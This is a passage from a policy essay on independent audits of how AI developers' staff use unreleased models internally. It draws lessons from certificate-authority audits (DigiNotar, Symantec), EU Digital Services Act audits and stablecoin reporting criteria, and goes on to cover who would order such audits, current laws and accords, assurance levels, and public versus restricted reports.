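Privacy law may also give employees a right to have personal data deleted, which is hard to reconcile with storage that never deletes anything. A developer can instead encrypt the text and destroy the key when deletion is required, making the text unreadable while its hash stays in the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether this satisfies EU privacy law depends on the circumstances. Staff could also easily destroy evidence this way, so the developer should require two people to approve the destruction of each key and should record the reason, and the auditor should check every case.

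The auditor's findings about gaps are sensitive too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) calls for developers to report whether they log all staff interactions with their internal models. It recommends putting this in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious insider could exploit details of the monitoring. An auditor who finds an unrecorded route could similarly identify it only in a confidential version of the report. The public version would give the share of seeded sessions missing from the records and state whether the developer has fixed the cause.

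## How earlier audits against purpose-written criteria have fared

Auditors have used purpose-written criteria before to audit unfamiliar subjects, including the companies that vouch for websites' identities, very large online platforms, and the reserves behind digital currencies. The outcome in each case depended mostly on whether outsiders could detect a failure, whether anyone could punish it, and how settled the criteria were.

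### WebTrust and the failure of DigiNotar

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the site. Browsers generally accept a certificate for any site from any authority they trust. Someone with access to a single authority's signing system could therefore help a criminal impersonate almost any bank.

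Accountants created WebTrust to address this risk. The US and Canadian accountancy institutes (AICPA and CICA) published a draft of the *WebTrust Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* for comment in February 2000. They issued the first version that July, according to the document history in CPA Canada's 2019 edition of the criteria. The Canadian institute now runs the programme and enrols the auditors, according to CPA Canada's *Overview of WebTrust services*.

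Two of the requirements for certificate authorities would suit an AI developer's model weights and records of model use. A certificate authority must create, back up and restore its signing keys under dual control, so that no employee can do it alone. It must also log what happens to keys and certificates, protect the logs from alteration, and have authorised staff review them periodically.

Browser and operating system makers, rather than the accountants, can enforce these requirements because a certificate authority can't sell its certificates once they stop trusting it. Microsoft's *Audit requirements*, for example, accepts either a WebTrust audit or one under a European standard, ETSI.

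DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had a WebTrust report on its "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. In the summer of 2011 an intruder took over all its certificate servers and created 531 rogue certificates, according to *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch government* (2012). Someone used one of them to intercept Iranians' connections to Google, affecting 298,140 internet addresses. SecurityWeek reported that investigators found a weak password, unpatched web servers and no secure central logging. An auditor who looked at the servers should have had a good chance of noticing these basic faults. But the WebTrust report covered only the extended validation criteria, so its auditor may not have tested the servers that the intruder entered first.

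It is not clear when DigiNotar discovered the intrusion. International Business Times' *DigiNotar Hackers Used 'Advanced Tools' for Intrusion, Report Says* includes a timeline in which the company's daily audit procedure detected the incident on 19 June, three weeks before the first rogue certificate. Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* puts the start of the attack more than a month before its discovery, which suggests DigiNotar discovered it in mid-July. Either way, DigiNotar knew for over a month before the public did, and it did not warn the browser makers.

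The public found out in late August, partly by luck. Google had built into its Chrome browser a list of the certificate authorities that Google used, so Chrome warned a user in Iran that something was wrong. Browser makers and the Dutch government then stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September. This severe punishment depended on a warning that worked for only a few sites, such as Google's.

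### Public logs and Symantec's certificates

After DigiNotar, Google engineers designed a system called Certificate Transparency, which works in four steps.

1. The authority sends each new certificate to public logs that only accept additions.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate soon, usually within a day.
3. The browser rejects a certificate that arrives without valid timestamps.
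4. Anyone can search the logs, so a bank can look for certificates in its name that it never requested.

The logs use hashes in much the same way as the outside digests described earlier, so an operator can't remove an entry unnoticed. The third step deals with the harder problem of entries that are never made. An authority can still leave a certificate out of the logs, but the certificate then won't work in browsers that require timestamps.

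In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued without Google's permission. Symantec's staff had created it while testing products, and the company dismissed those responsible. This was another case of staff misusing access they needed for their jobs. Symantec reported 23 such test certificates, covering five organisations. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google found several more using only the logs "and a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for website names nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016.

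In January 2017 a researcher searching the logs found more improper certificates, many of them from CrossCert, a Korean partner that issued certificates on Symantec's behalf. Symantec identified 127. CrossCert's auditor had given it clean opinions for the year to June 2016. Symantec pointed out that CrossCert had issued all 127 either before or after the period those opinions covered, which is a fair defence of the auditor.

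At another partner, CertSuperior, the auditor did report that untrusted staff had access to the system for issuing certificates, according to a Mozilla draft. Symantec made the partner fix this within 90 days, but nobody checked the certificates CertSuperior had already issued until Symantec decided to close the whole partner programme. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* adds that four partners were technically able to issue extended validation certificates without having had the audit for those certificates.

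Symantec's own auditors had also qualified their opinions on six points. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, called six "a lot". But it had not objected when it received the reports, and it decided that acting on them later would be unreasonable. The auditors had reported the problems, but the readers did not respond adequately.

Google and Mozilla phased out their trust in Symantec's certificates during 2018, after Symantec had sold its certificate business. Mozilla had already distrusted two other authorities, WoSign and StartCom, in 2016. It told them they could reapply if they changed their operations, policies and audits and publicly logged their new certificates, according to the PKI Consortium (2016). Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from EY's Hong Kong firm, which had audited WoSign. No reader of a SOC 2 report has comparable power over an auditor.

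Browser makers have also acted on compliance failures without waiting for auditors. Deloitte signed the *2024 AffirmTrust WebTrust for CA Report* on 21 May 2024. Five weeks later, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from AffirmTrust and its parent company, Entrust, because of a pattern of compliance failures.

Browser makers still require the audits, because a public log shows which certificates an authority issued but not how it guards its keys. If one engineer could use a signing key alone but hadn't yet done so, the log would show no sign of the problem.

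### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires each to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result or audit the same service for more than ten years in a row. It also can't have sold the company other services related to the audited subjects in the previous 12 months. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to set out what it will do, and must justify rejecting any recommendation. It then has to publish the reports.

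*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* sets the rules for these audits. It requires reasonable assurance, as in a SOC 2 examination. The accounting firms typically work under ISAE 3000. The auditor grades compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative, and one negative grade makes the overall opinion negative.

The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

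| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |

The overall opinions look alarming mainly because a single failed duty is enough to make an opinion negative. If a service had 60 duties and a 6 percent chance of failing each one independently, it would have a 2 percent chance (0.94^60) of avoiding a negative opinion. A SOC 2 auditor with the same results might well give a clean opinion and list the failures as exceptions. The grades on individual duties are much more informative than the overall opinions.

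KPMG reads the fall in negative conclusions from 11 to 6 percent as steady improvement. It may be right, although it audits some of these platforms itself. But the three grades add up to 100 percent, so KPMG seems to have left out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. The share of negatives would therefore also fall if an auditor stopped giving conclusions on duties it would otherwise have graded negative.

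In the 2024 round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), FTI Consulting gave X negative conclusions on how it assessed and reduced risks to society, a subject the European Commission was already investigating. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired a different firm, BDO, for the next round. BDO gave no conclusion on duties under investigation, following guidance from its industry group, the European Contact Group, whose members also include EY, Deloitte and KPMG.

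The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, replies that the law contains no exemption on these grounds, and that an investigation is a reason to look harder. The auditors' caution is understandable, since the Commission could later contradict them and expose them to legal claims. But an auditor can always say that somebody else may know more, and readers then learn nothing about the duties most in doubt.

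On 3 December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had neither properly assessed nor reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the risk as "largely unchanged" over four annual assessments. The Commission had opened its investigation in April 2024. In its first report, also in 2024, Meta's auditor declined to conclude whether the company had met its duties to assess and reduce risk.

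Undefined criteria are the other main difficulty. The law requires platforms to act against users who "frequently" post illegal content but does not define "frequently" with a number. Holznagel found that EY copied the legal text into its Facebook report as the criterion and added Meta's own definition of seven violations in a year. EY's contract stated that it would not give legal interpretations. In Holznagel's view, an auditor who works this way tests whether the company complies with its own reading of the law. The Commission's rules partly encourage this, because they require auditors to base the criteria on information that includes the platform's benchmarks.

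KPMG, one of the auditors, attributes the many comments on the risk assessment duties to their "broad and subjective interpretation" and asks for more guidance. Auditors also disagree about how to grade. In 2025 X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, although it had not failed X on any single duty. Facebook's auditor faced the same difficulty and gave no overall opinion.

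Auditors gave platforms negative grades much more often on concrete duties than on vague ones. One concrete duty is to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they reported, and how they can appeal. In 2025, 43 percent of the audit reports gave a negative grade on that duty. No report gave a negative grade on recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see. That doesn't show that recommender systems were in better order. EY expressly gave no assurance on the design or operation of YouTube's algorithms. Holznagel also notes campaigners' finding that personalised recommendations on Facebook don't stay off after a user switches them off. EY's report did not mention this fault.

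The third round of reports is still coming out. Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI failed Pornhub on protecting minors for a second year, rejecting Pornhub's reasons for not checking ages across the whole site. So an auditor can disagree with a client about what the law requires and still be rehired.

OpenAI will soon have to commission one of these audits, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. The audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies OpenAI, so the first report should be complete by about the end of 2027. The audit will cover the public service, not staff use of unreleased models.

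### The AICPA's stablecoin criteria

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar. Accountants began reporting on whether issuers had enough dollars before there were common criteria for such reports. These reports can badly mislead holders. In a 2021 settlement, New York's attorney general found that the cash supposedly backing Tether, the largest stablecoin, had reached Tether's account only on the morning in 2017 when an accounting firm checked it.

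The AICPA issued its *2025 Criteria for Stablecoin Reporting* in March 2025. It defined terms first, because one issuer might count tokens it had created but not yet sold while another left them out. Under the criteria, an issuer reports the tokens that holders can redeem, the assets available to redeem them, and a comparison of the two. The AICPA wrote separate criteria for the controls over issuing tokens and safeguarding assets. Defining terms first seems sensible for records of AI use too, since nobody can test whether the records are complete until everyone agrees on what counts as a session.

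Uptake is hard to judge because there appears to be no public count of issuers that use the criteria, and large ones such as Circle already published monthly accountants' reports. Demand for this work is more certain, because the GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025 and takes effect by January 2027, will require US issuers to have an accounting firm examine their reserve reports every month. Congress didn't require issuers to use the AICPA's criteria, but a firm that needs criteria quickly will probably use them because they already exist.

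It is too early to say whether the criteria work. They have some advantages that certificate audits lacked in 2011. Anyone can count the tokens on a public blockchain, so holders have to trust the accountant only about the reserves. Holders can also punish an issuer within hours by selling its tokens. When Circle disclosed in March 2023 that $3.3 billion of its reserves were stuck in a failed bank, its dollar token briefly traded below 90 cents.

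### How internal model use compares

| | Website certificates | Large platforms | Stablecoins | Internal model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the criteria | Accountants, later with browser makers and certificate authorities | EU lawmakers, with platforms defining many terms | The AICPA | Nobody yet |
| Who outside can detect a failure | Anyone who searches the public logs | Users, researchers and campaigners, for what they can see | Anyone, for the number of tokens | Almost nobody |
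| Who can punish it | Browser makers | The European Commission, with fines of up to 6% of turnover | Holders, and regulators under the new law | No body with this specific task |
| How settled the criteria are | Well settled | Settled for concrete duties only | New, but narrow | Not settled |

The lack of criteria is probably the easiest gap to close. The accountants took only five months to turn a draft of WebTrust into a first version, though they have been revising it ever since. For network security, CPA Canada's *WebTrust Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* (2024) takes its requirements from a forum of browser makers and certificate authorities. In the platform audits, where nobody had written such criteria, the audited companies defined "frequently" themselves. AI developers would very likely do the same with a duty to use models "responsibly".

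Improper internal use of an AI model is much harder to detect than a false certificate. A bank can spot a false certificate because it knows which ones it requested. If a researcher uses an unreleased model to look for flaws in a hospital's software, the hospital has no comparable record to check against, and the developer could hardly publish what its staff typed. The nearest substitutes are the seeded sessions and independent computing totals described earlier, and both require an auditor the developer has let in.

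A developer could still copy the third step of Certificate Transparency by making the software that runs the model reject any request without a signed receipt from a log kept outside the company. But the developer controls that software, whereas no certificate authority could change how other companies' browsers worked. A cloud supplier that owned the chips might be able to enforce the check, but a developer with its own data centres would have to be trusted not to run a second copy of the model without the check.

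Three precedents are a small sample, and they probably make audits look worse than they are, because the failures that audits prevent seldom become public. Even so, when DigiNotar failed, the criteria for certificate authorities were eleven years old and browser makers could already put an authority out of business, but they had no reliable way to detect an authority's failures. An attestation on internal model use would start with the same problem, and no one would have the browser makers' power to enforce it.

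## Deciding who orders the audit, who reads it and what follows

Customers, insurers, directors, investors and governments each have some power over how an AI developer uses its models internally, but nobody has as much as the browser makers have in their own field.

### What each party could do with the same result

Suppose an auditor runs 60 seeded sessions on an unreleased model, and three leave no record because one server stopped sending records in April. How much the gap matters to the developer depends on who ordered the audit.

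A bank that buys the developer's API would see the report only if its contract entitled it to. The bank could refuse to renew, but it has little reason to, because the gap doesn't affect the service it buys. Some developers hardly need customers. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritise releasing products.

An insurer has a better reason to care because it might have to pay for the damage. If it offered a 2 percent discount on a $50 million annual premium in return for a clean report, the developer would save $1 million a year. But Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers are moving to exclude harm from AI altogether. They also think insurance suits the risks of deployed systems better than the far more uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Internal use of an unreleased model seems closer to development.

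The board's audit committee could order an audit immediately, see the full report and have the access route closed that day. But directors act for the company, so they may prefer to fix the fault without telling anyone.

Shareholders in a listed developer see only what it publishes, and a section 404 opinion would rarely cover internal use of its models. They can sell their shares or vote against directors, though a founder who controls most of the votes can ignore them. Investors in a private funding round are better placed because they can demand the audit report before they invest.

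Only a government could require every developer to be audited, including one with no customers or insurance. It would first need a law, and officials who can understand the report. It could start sooner as a customer, by requiring audits when it buys AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for sensitive work such as health and defence.

| Party | What it could demand | What it would see | What it could do about a bad result |
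|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | A report, as a term of the contract | A restricted report, under a confidentiality agreement | Stop buying |
| Insurer | A report, as a condition of cover | Probably the full report | Raise the price, exclude the risk or refuse cover |
| Audit committee | Any audit it wants | Everything | Order repairs, restrict use, discipline executives |
| Investors | A public report, or a private one before investing | Usually only what the company publishes | Sell, withhold money or vote against directors |
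| Government | An audit of every developer, if the law allows | The full report, if the law says so | Fine the developer or stop it from using the model |

The best arrangement is probably for the audit committee to appoint the auditor, and for the auditor to send the full report to the committee and a regulator on the same day, so that management can't soften it first.

The parties should also agree on the consequences before the audit starts. For example, the developer might have to close any route that fails the test until recording works again, and accept monthly tests after a second failure. Brundage and colleagues say that if the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors may.

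### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice all deal with internal use. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, they require developers to plan how they will manage the risks of internal use, and to report on their safeguards and the risks that remain.

None of the three requires a developer to keep a record of each use, or to have an outsider audit such records.

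Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of how it has assessed those risks. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk, but the developer decides how much to use them. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore be penalized for falsely claiming to log all staff use, but might not be penalized for failing to log it if it had never claimed to.

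The RAISE Act is similar. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes regular independent evaluation as going beyond what California and New York require.

The EU Code comes closest to requiring an audit. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security measures include limiting access to unreleased models' weights to the people and software that need it, and auditing those permissions at least every six months. This audit is essentially an access review, so it wouldn't cover records of model use. The Code also requires signatories to make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about how the company manages serious risks. Gomez and colleagues point out that the company can choose who does this and how, so it need not hire an outsider.

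### The White House accord

In late September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that legislation might follow.

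The signatories are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. In December they agreed to dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. By the same date in January, it aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

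Oddly, the auditor arrives a month before the standards it might test. Nobody has yet fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls must monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the American outlet Semafor. A company could apparently meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to examine only its public models. Anyone who wants internal use covered should try to get it into the definition of "key areas" while the text is still open.

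### Bills in Congress, and evaluators inside the company

In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups wrote that auditing must be "both mandatory and conducted independently", and asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had by then approved 11 AI bills, including one that would require outside audits of advanced developers, but that none had reached the House floor.

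*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals, none of which is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The latter two would rely on independent verification organisations for testing. All three bills concentrate on what models can do, and it isn't clear that any would lead to checks of records showing how staff use the models. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply for 18 months, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until December 2028.

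Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that includes both kinds of check. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists "testing and auditing" and "embedded evaluators" as separate principles. Embedded evaluators are outsiders with access much like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. The other three principles are risk assessments, limits on AI that improves itself without human involvement, and control over the general pace of development.

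An embedded evaluator and a yearly auditor would notice different things. Suppose a research team sets up an unrecorded route to a model in March. An evaluator who sits near the team might hear about it that week. An auditor who arrives in September and tests only the routes on the company's list could miss it. But the evaluator couldn't say what share of 2 million sessions left a record, because that takes a planned test against fixed criteria. After a year of sharing an office with the researchers, the evaluator might also find it awkward to report them.

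A developer could sensibly have both an embedded evaluator and an attestation, and let the evaluator tell the auditor about anything missing from the list. If it can have only one, the evaluator is probably better for spotting a new danger quickly, and the attestation is better for readers who need to compare results between companies.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI developers.

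| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can show about internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of one system, a few internal documents, the company's written statements | Very little beyond the system audited |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, past incidents, staff interviews | Whether practice matches policy in the areas sampled, but not whether the company has hidden a system |
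| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, detailed logs and computing accounts, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs everywhere, checks on the hardware itself, unannounced inspections by several teams | Even fairly small hidden uses of a model, and copies with the safeguards removed |

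Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and governments invested heavily.

A yearly attestation of use records would have roughly the depth of AAL-2, since it would take months and rely on logs, computing records and interviews. It would be much narrower, because a full AAL-2 audit also covers how the company tests its models and decides to release them. Seeded sessions and independent computing totals would bring it closer to AAL-3, but an AAL-3 auditor must also be free to look anywhere, and someone other than the developer must pay for the audit.

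The work described here would count as moderate assurance on this scale, even though an accountant's examination gives "reasonable assurance", which sounds close to "high".

Timing is another weakness of a yearly audit. Anthropic's staff could use its model Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. An auditor can read the records of those weeks later, but can't run seeded sessions in them. If the auditor runs such sessions in one random fortnight a year, the fortnight has about a 15 percent chance of overlapping a given six-week period (8 weeks out of 52). The developer should therefore have to tell the auditor whenever staff get access to a much stronger model, so that the auditor can test the new routes at once. Brundage and colleagues similarly want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the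 facts behind them change.

### Internal auditors and the developers' own position

A company's internal auditors, who report to the board instead of the managers they examine, could run these tests at any time. Gomez and colleagues describe how an AI developer might set up an internal audit function to review its models, the systems around them and how the company makes decisions. The system reviews cover access to unreleased models and monitoring of their use. Gomez and colleagues rate these reviews as medium in cost and disruption, because the work mostly doesn't interfere with a model's release. They favour a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive on the staff brings in outside specialists.

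Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. At that pace, a yearly report would span about three releases, while an internal team could test each one.

Brundage and colleagues don't think internal audit is independent enough to give credible assurance by itself. They seem right about readers outside the company, who can't tell whether the board listened. Internal auditors could still run seeded sessions every month, and the outside auditor could repeat some of them each year and check that no bad results had disappeared.

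The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, takes a narrower view of outside scrutiny. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessors can, "where appropriate", confirm a developer's own tests of a model, test the model by different methods, or supply skills the developer lacks. The Forum says these assessments complement internal processes but don't replace them, and it leaves "broader AI auditing practices" out of the report.

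An attestation of use records resembles the first of these, because the auditor checks a claim the company has already made about what its staff did. The Forum's report, however, is about what models can do. Its reason for caution is fair, since assessors lack common technical standards and their results are hard to compare. That reason is weaker for use records, because an auditor can count missing sessions the same way at every company. The phrase "where appropriate" also leaves the decision to the developer, whose own staff the audit is about.

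### A restricted or a public report

A restricted report can identify gaps that a dishonest employee could exploit. A developer may also be more willing to order an audit if it knows that competitors won't read the result.

However, most people whom misuse could harm would never see a restricted report. A researcher might secretly attack the software of a hospital that isn't the developer's customer, and the hospital can't sign a confidentiality agreement with every developer.

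Brundage and colleagues propose several versions of the audit report. The board, relevant executives and in some cases regulators would get the full version. Other staff and government bodies could get a lightly redacted one. The public would get a summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove.

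Publishing a summary of the audit seems right, provided the developer makes that promise before the audit begins. Otherwise, if ten developers order audits and the four with bad results keep quiet, the public sees only six clean reports. The promise should also cover an audit that the auditor could not finish. The developer could reasonably delay the summary while it fixes an open gap, but only up to a fixed limit, such as 90 days.

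### Secrets, cost, expertise and false comfort

Developers may object that auditors would learn their trade secrets. Few of the tests require reading what staff typed, but an auditor still has to know every route to the company's best model. Companies handle similar risks in mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential papers and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. A developer can also give auditors devices that it monitors. The objection is stronger when one audit firm serves several developers, because its staff may carry ideas between them. Separate teams would help, though a small firm may not have enough people.

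Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. At the rate implied by the half-year revenue reported around its listing, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 16 minutes. The time engineers spend answering the auditor's questions may matter more than the fee. For a small developer, the fee could be a serious expense, which is a reason to require the audit only above some level of computing power or revenue.

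Qualified auditors are harder to find. The Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for containing far more about overriding state laws than about the institutions that would do the assessments, most of which do not exist yet. Six companies now have to hire auditors within weeks, so some may hire whichever auditors are available.

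The shortage of auditors affects checks of use records less than tests of dangerous abilities, because ordinary IT auditors can do much of the work of checking records. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers to fill part of the gap. They also warn that auditors may turn down the riskiest clients for fear of lawsuits, and propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

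False reassurance seems the hardest objection to answer. Brundage and colleagues describe audits that are right about what they examined but still mislead, for example because they covered only the company's best-behaved system. A developer with a clean report on its use records might advertise that outsiders had found its internal use "safe", when the auditor had found only that the records were reliable. The auditor can state the level of assurance and the exclusions on the first page, and the contract can forbid the word "safe". Those steps should help regulators and insurers, who read such reports as part of their work, but probably help the public less, since companies still call themselves "SOC 2 certified" after years of complaints from accountants.

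The harm would be greater if a clean report also brought legal benefits. Some people have proposed protecting developers from lawsuits if they submit to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in return for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off, because the developer would have less reason to fix what the auditor missed.
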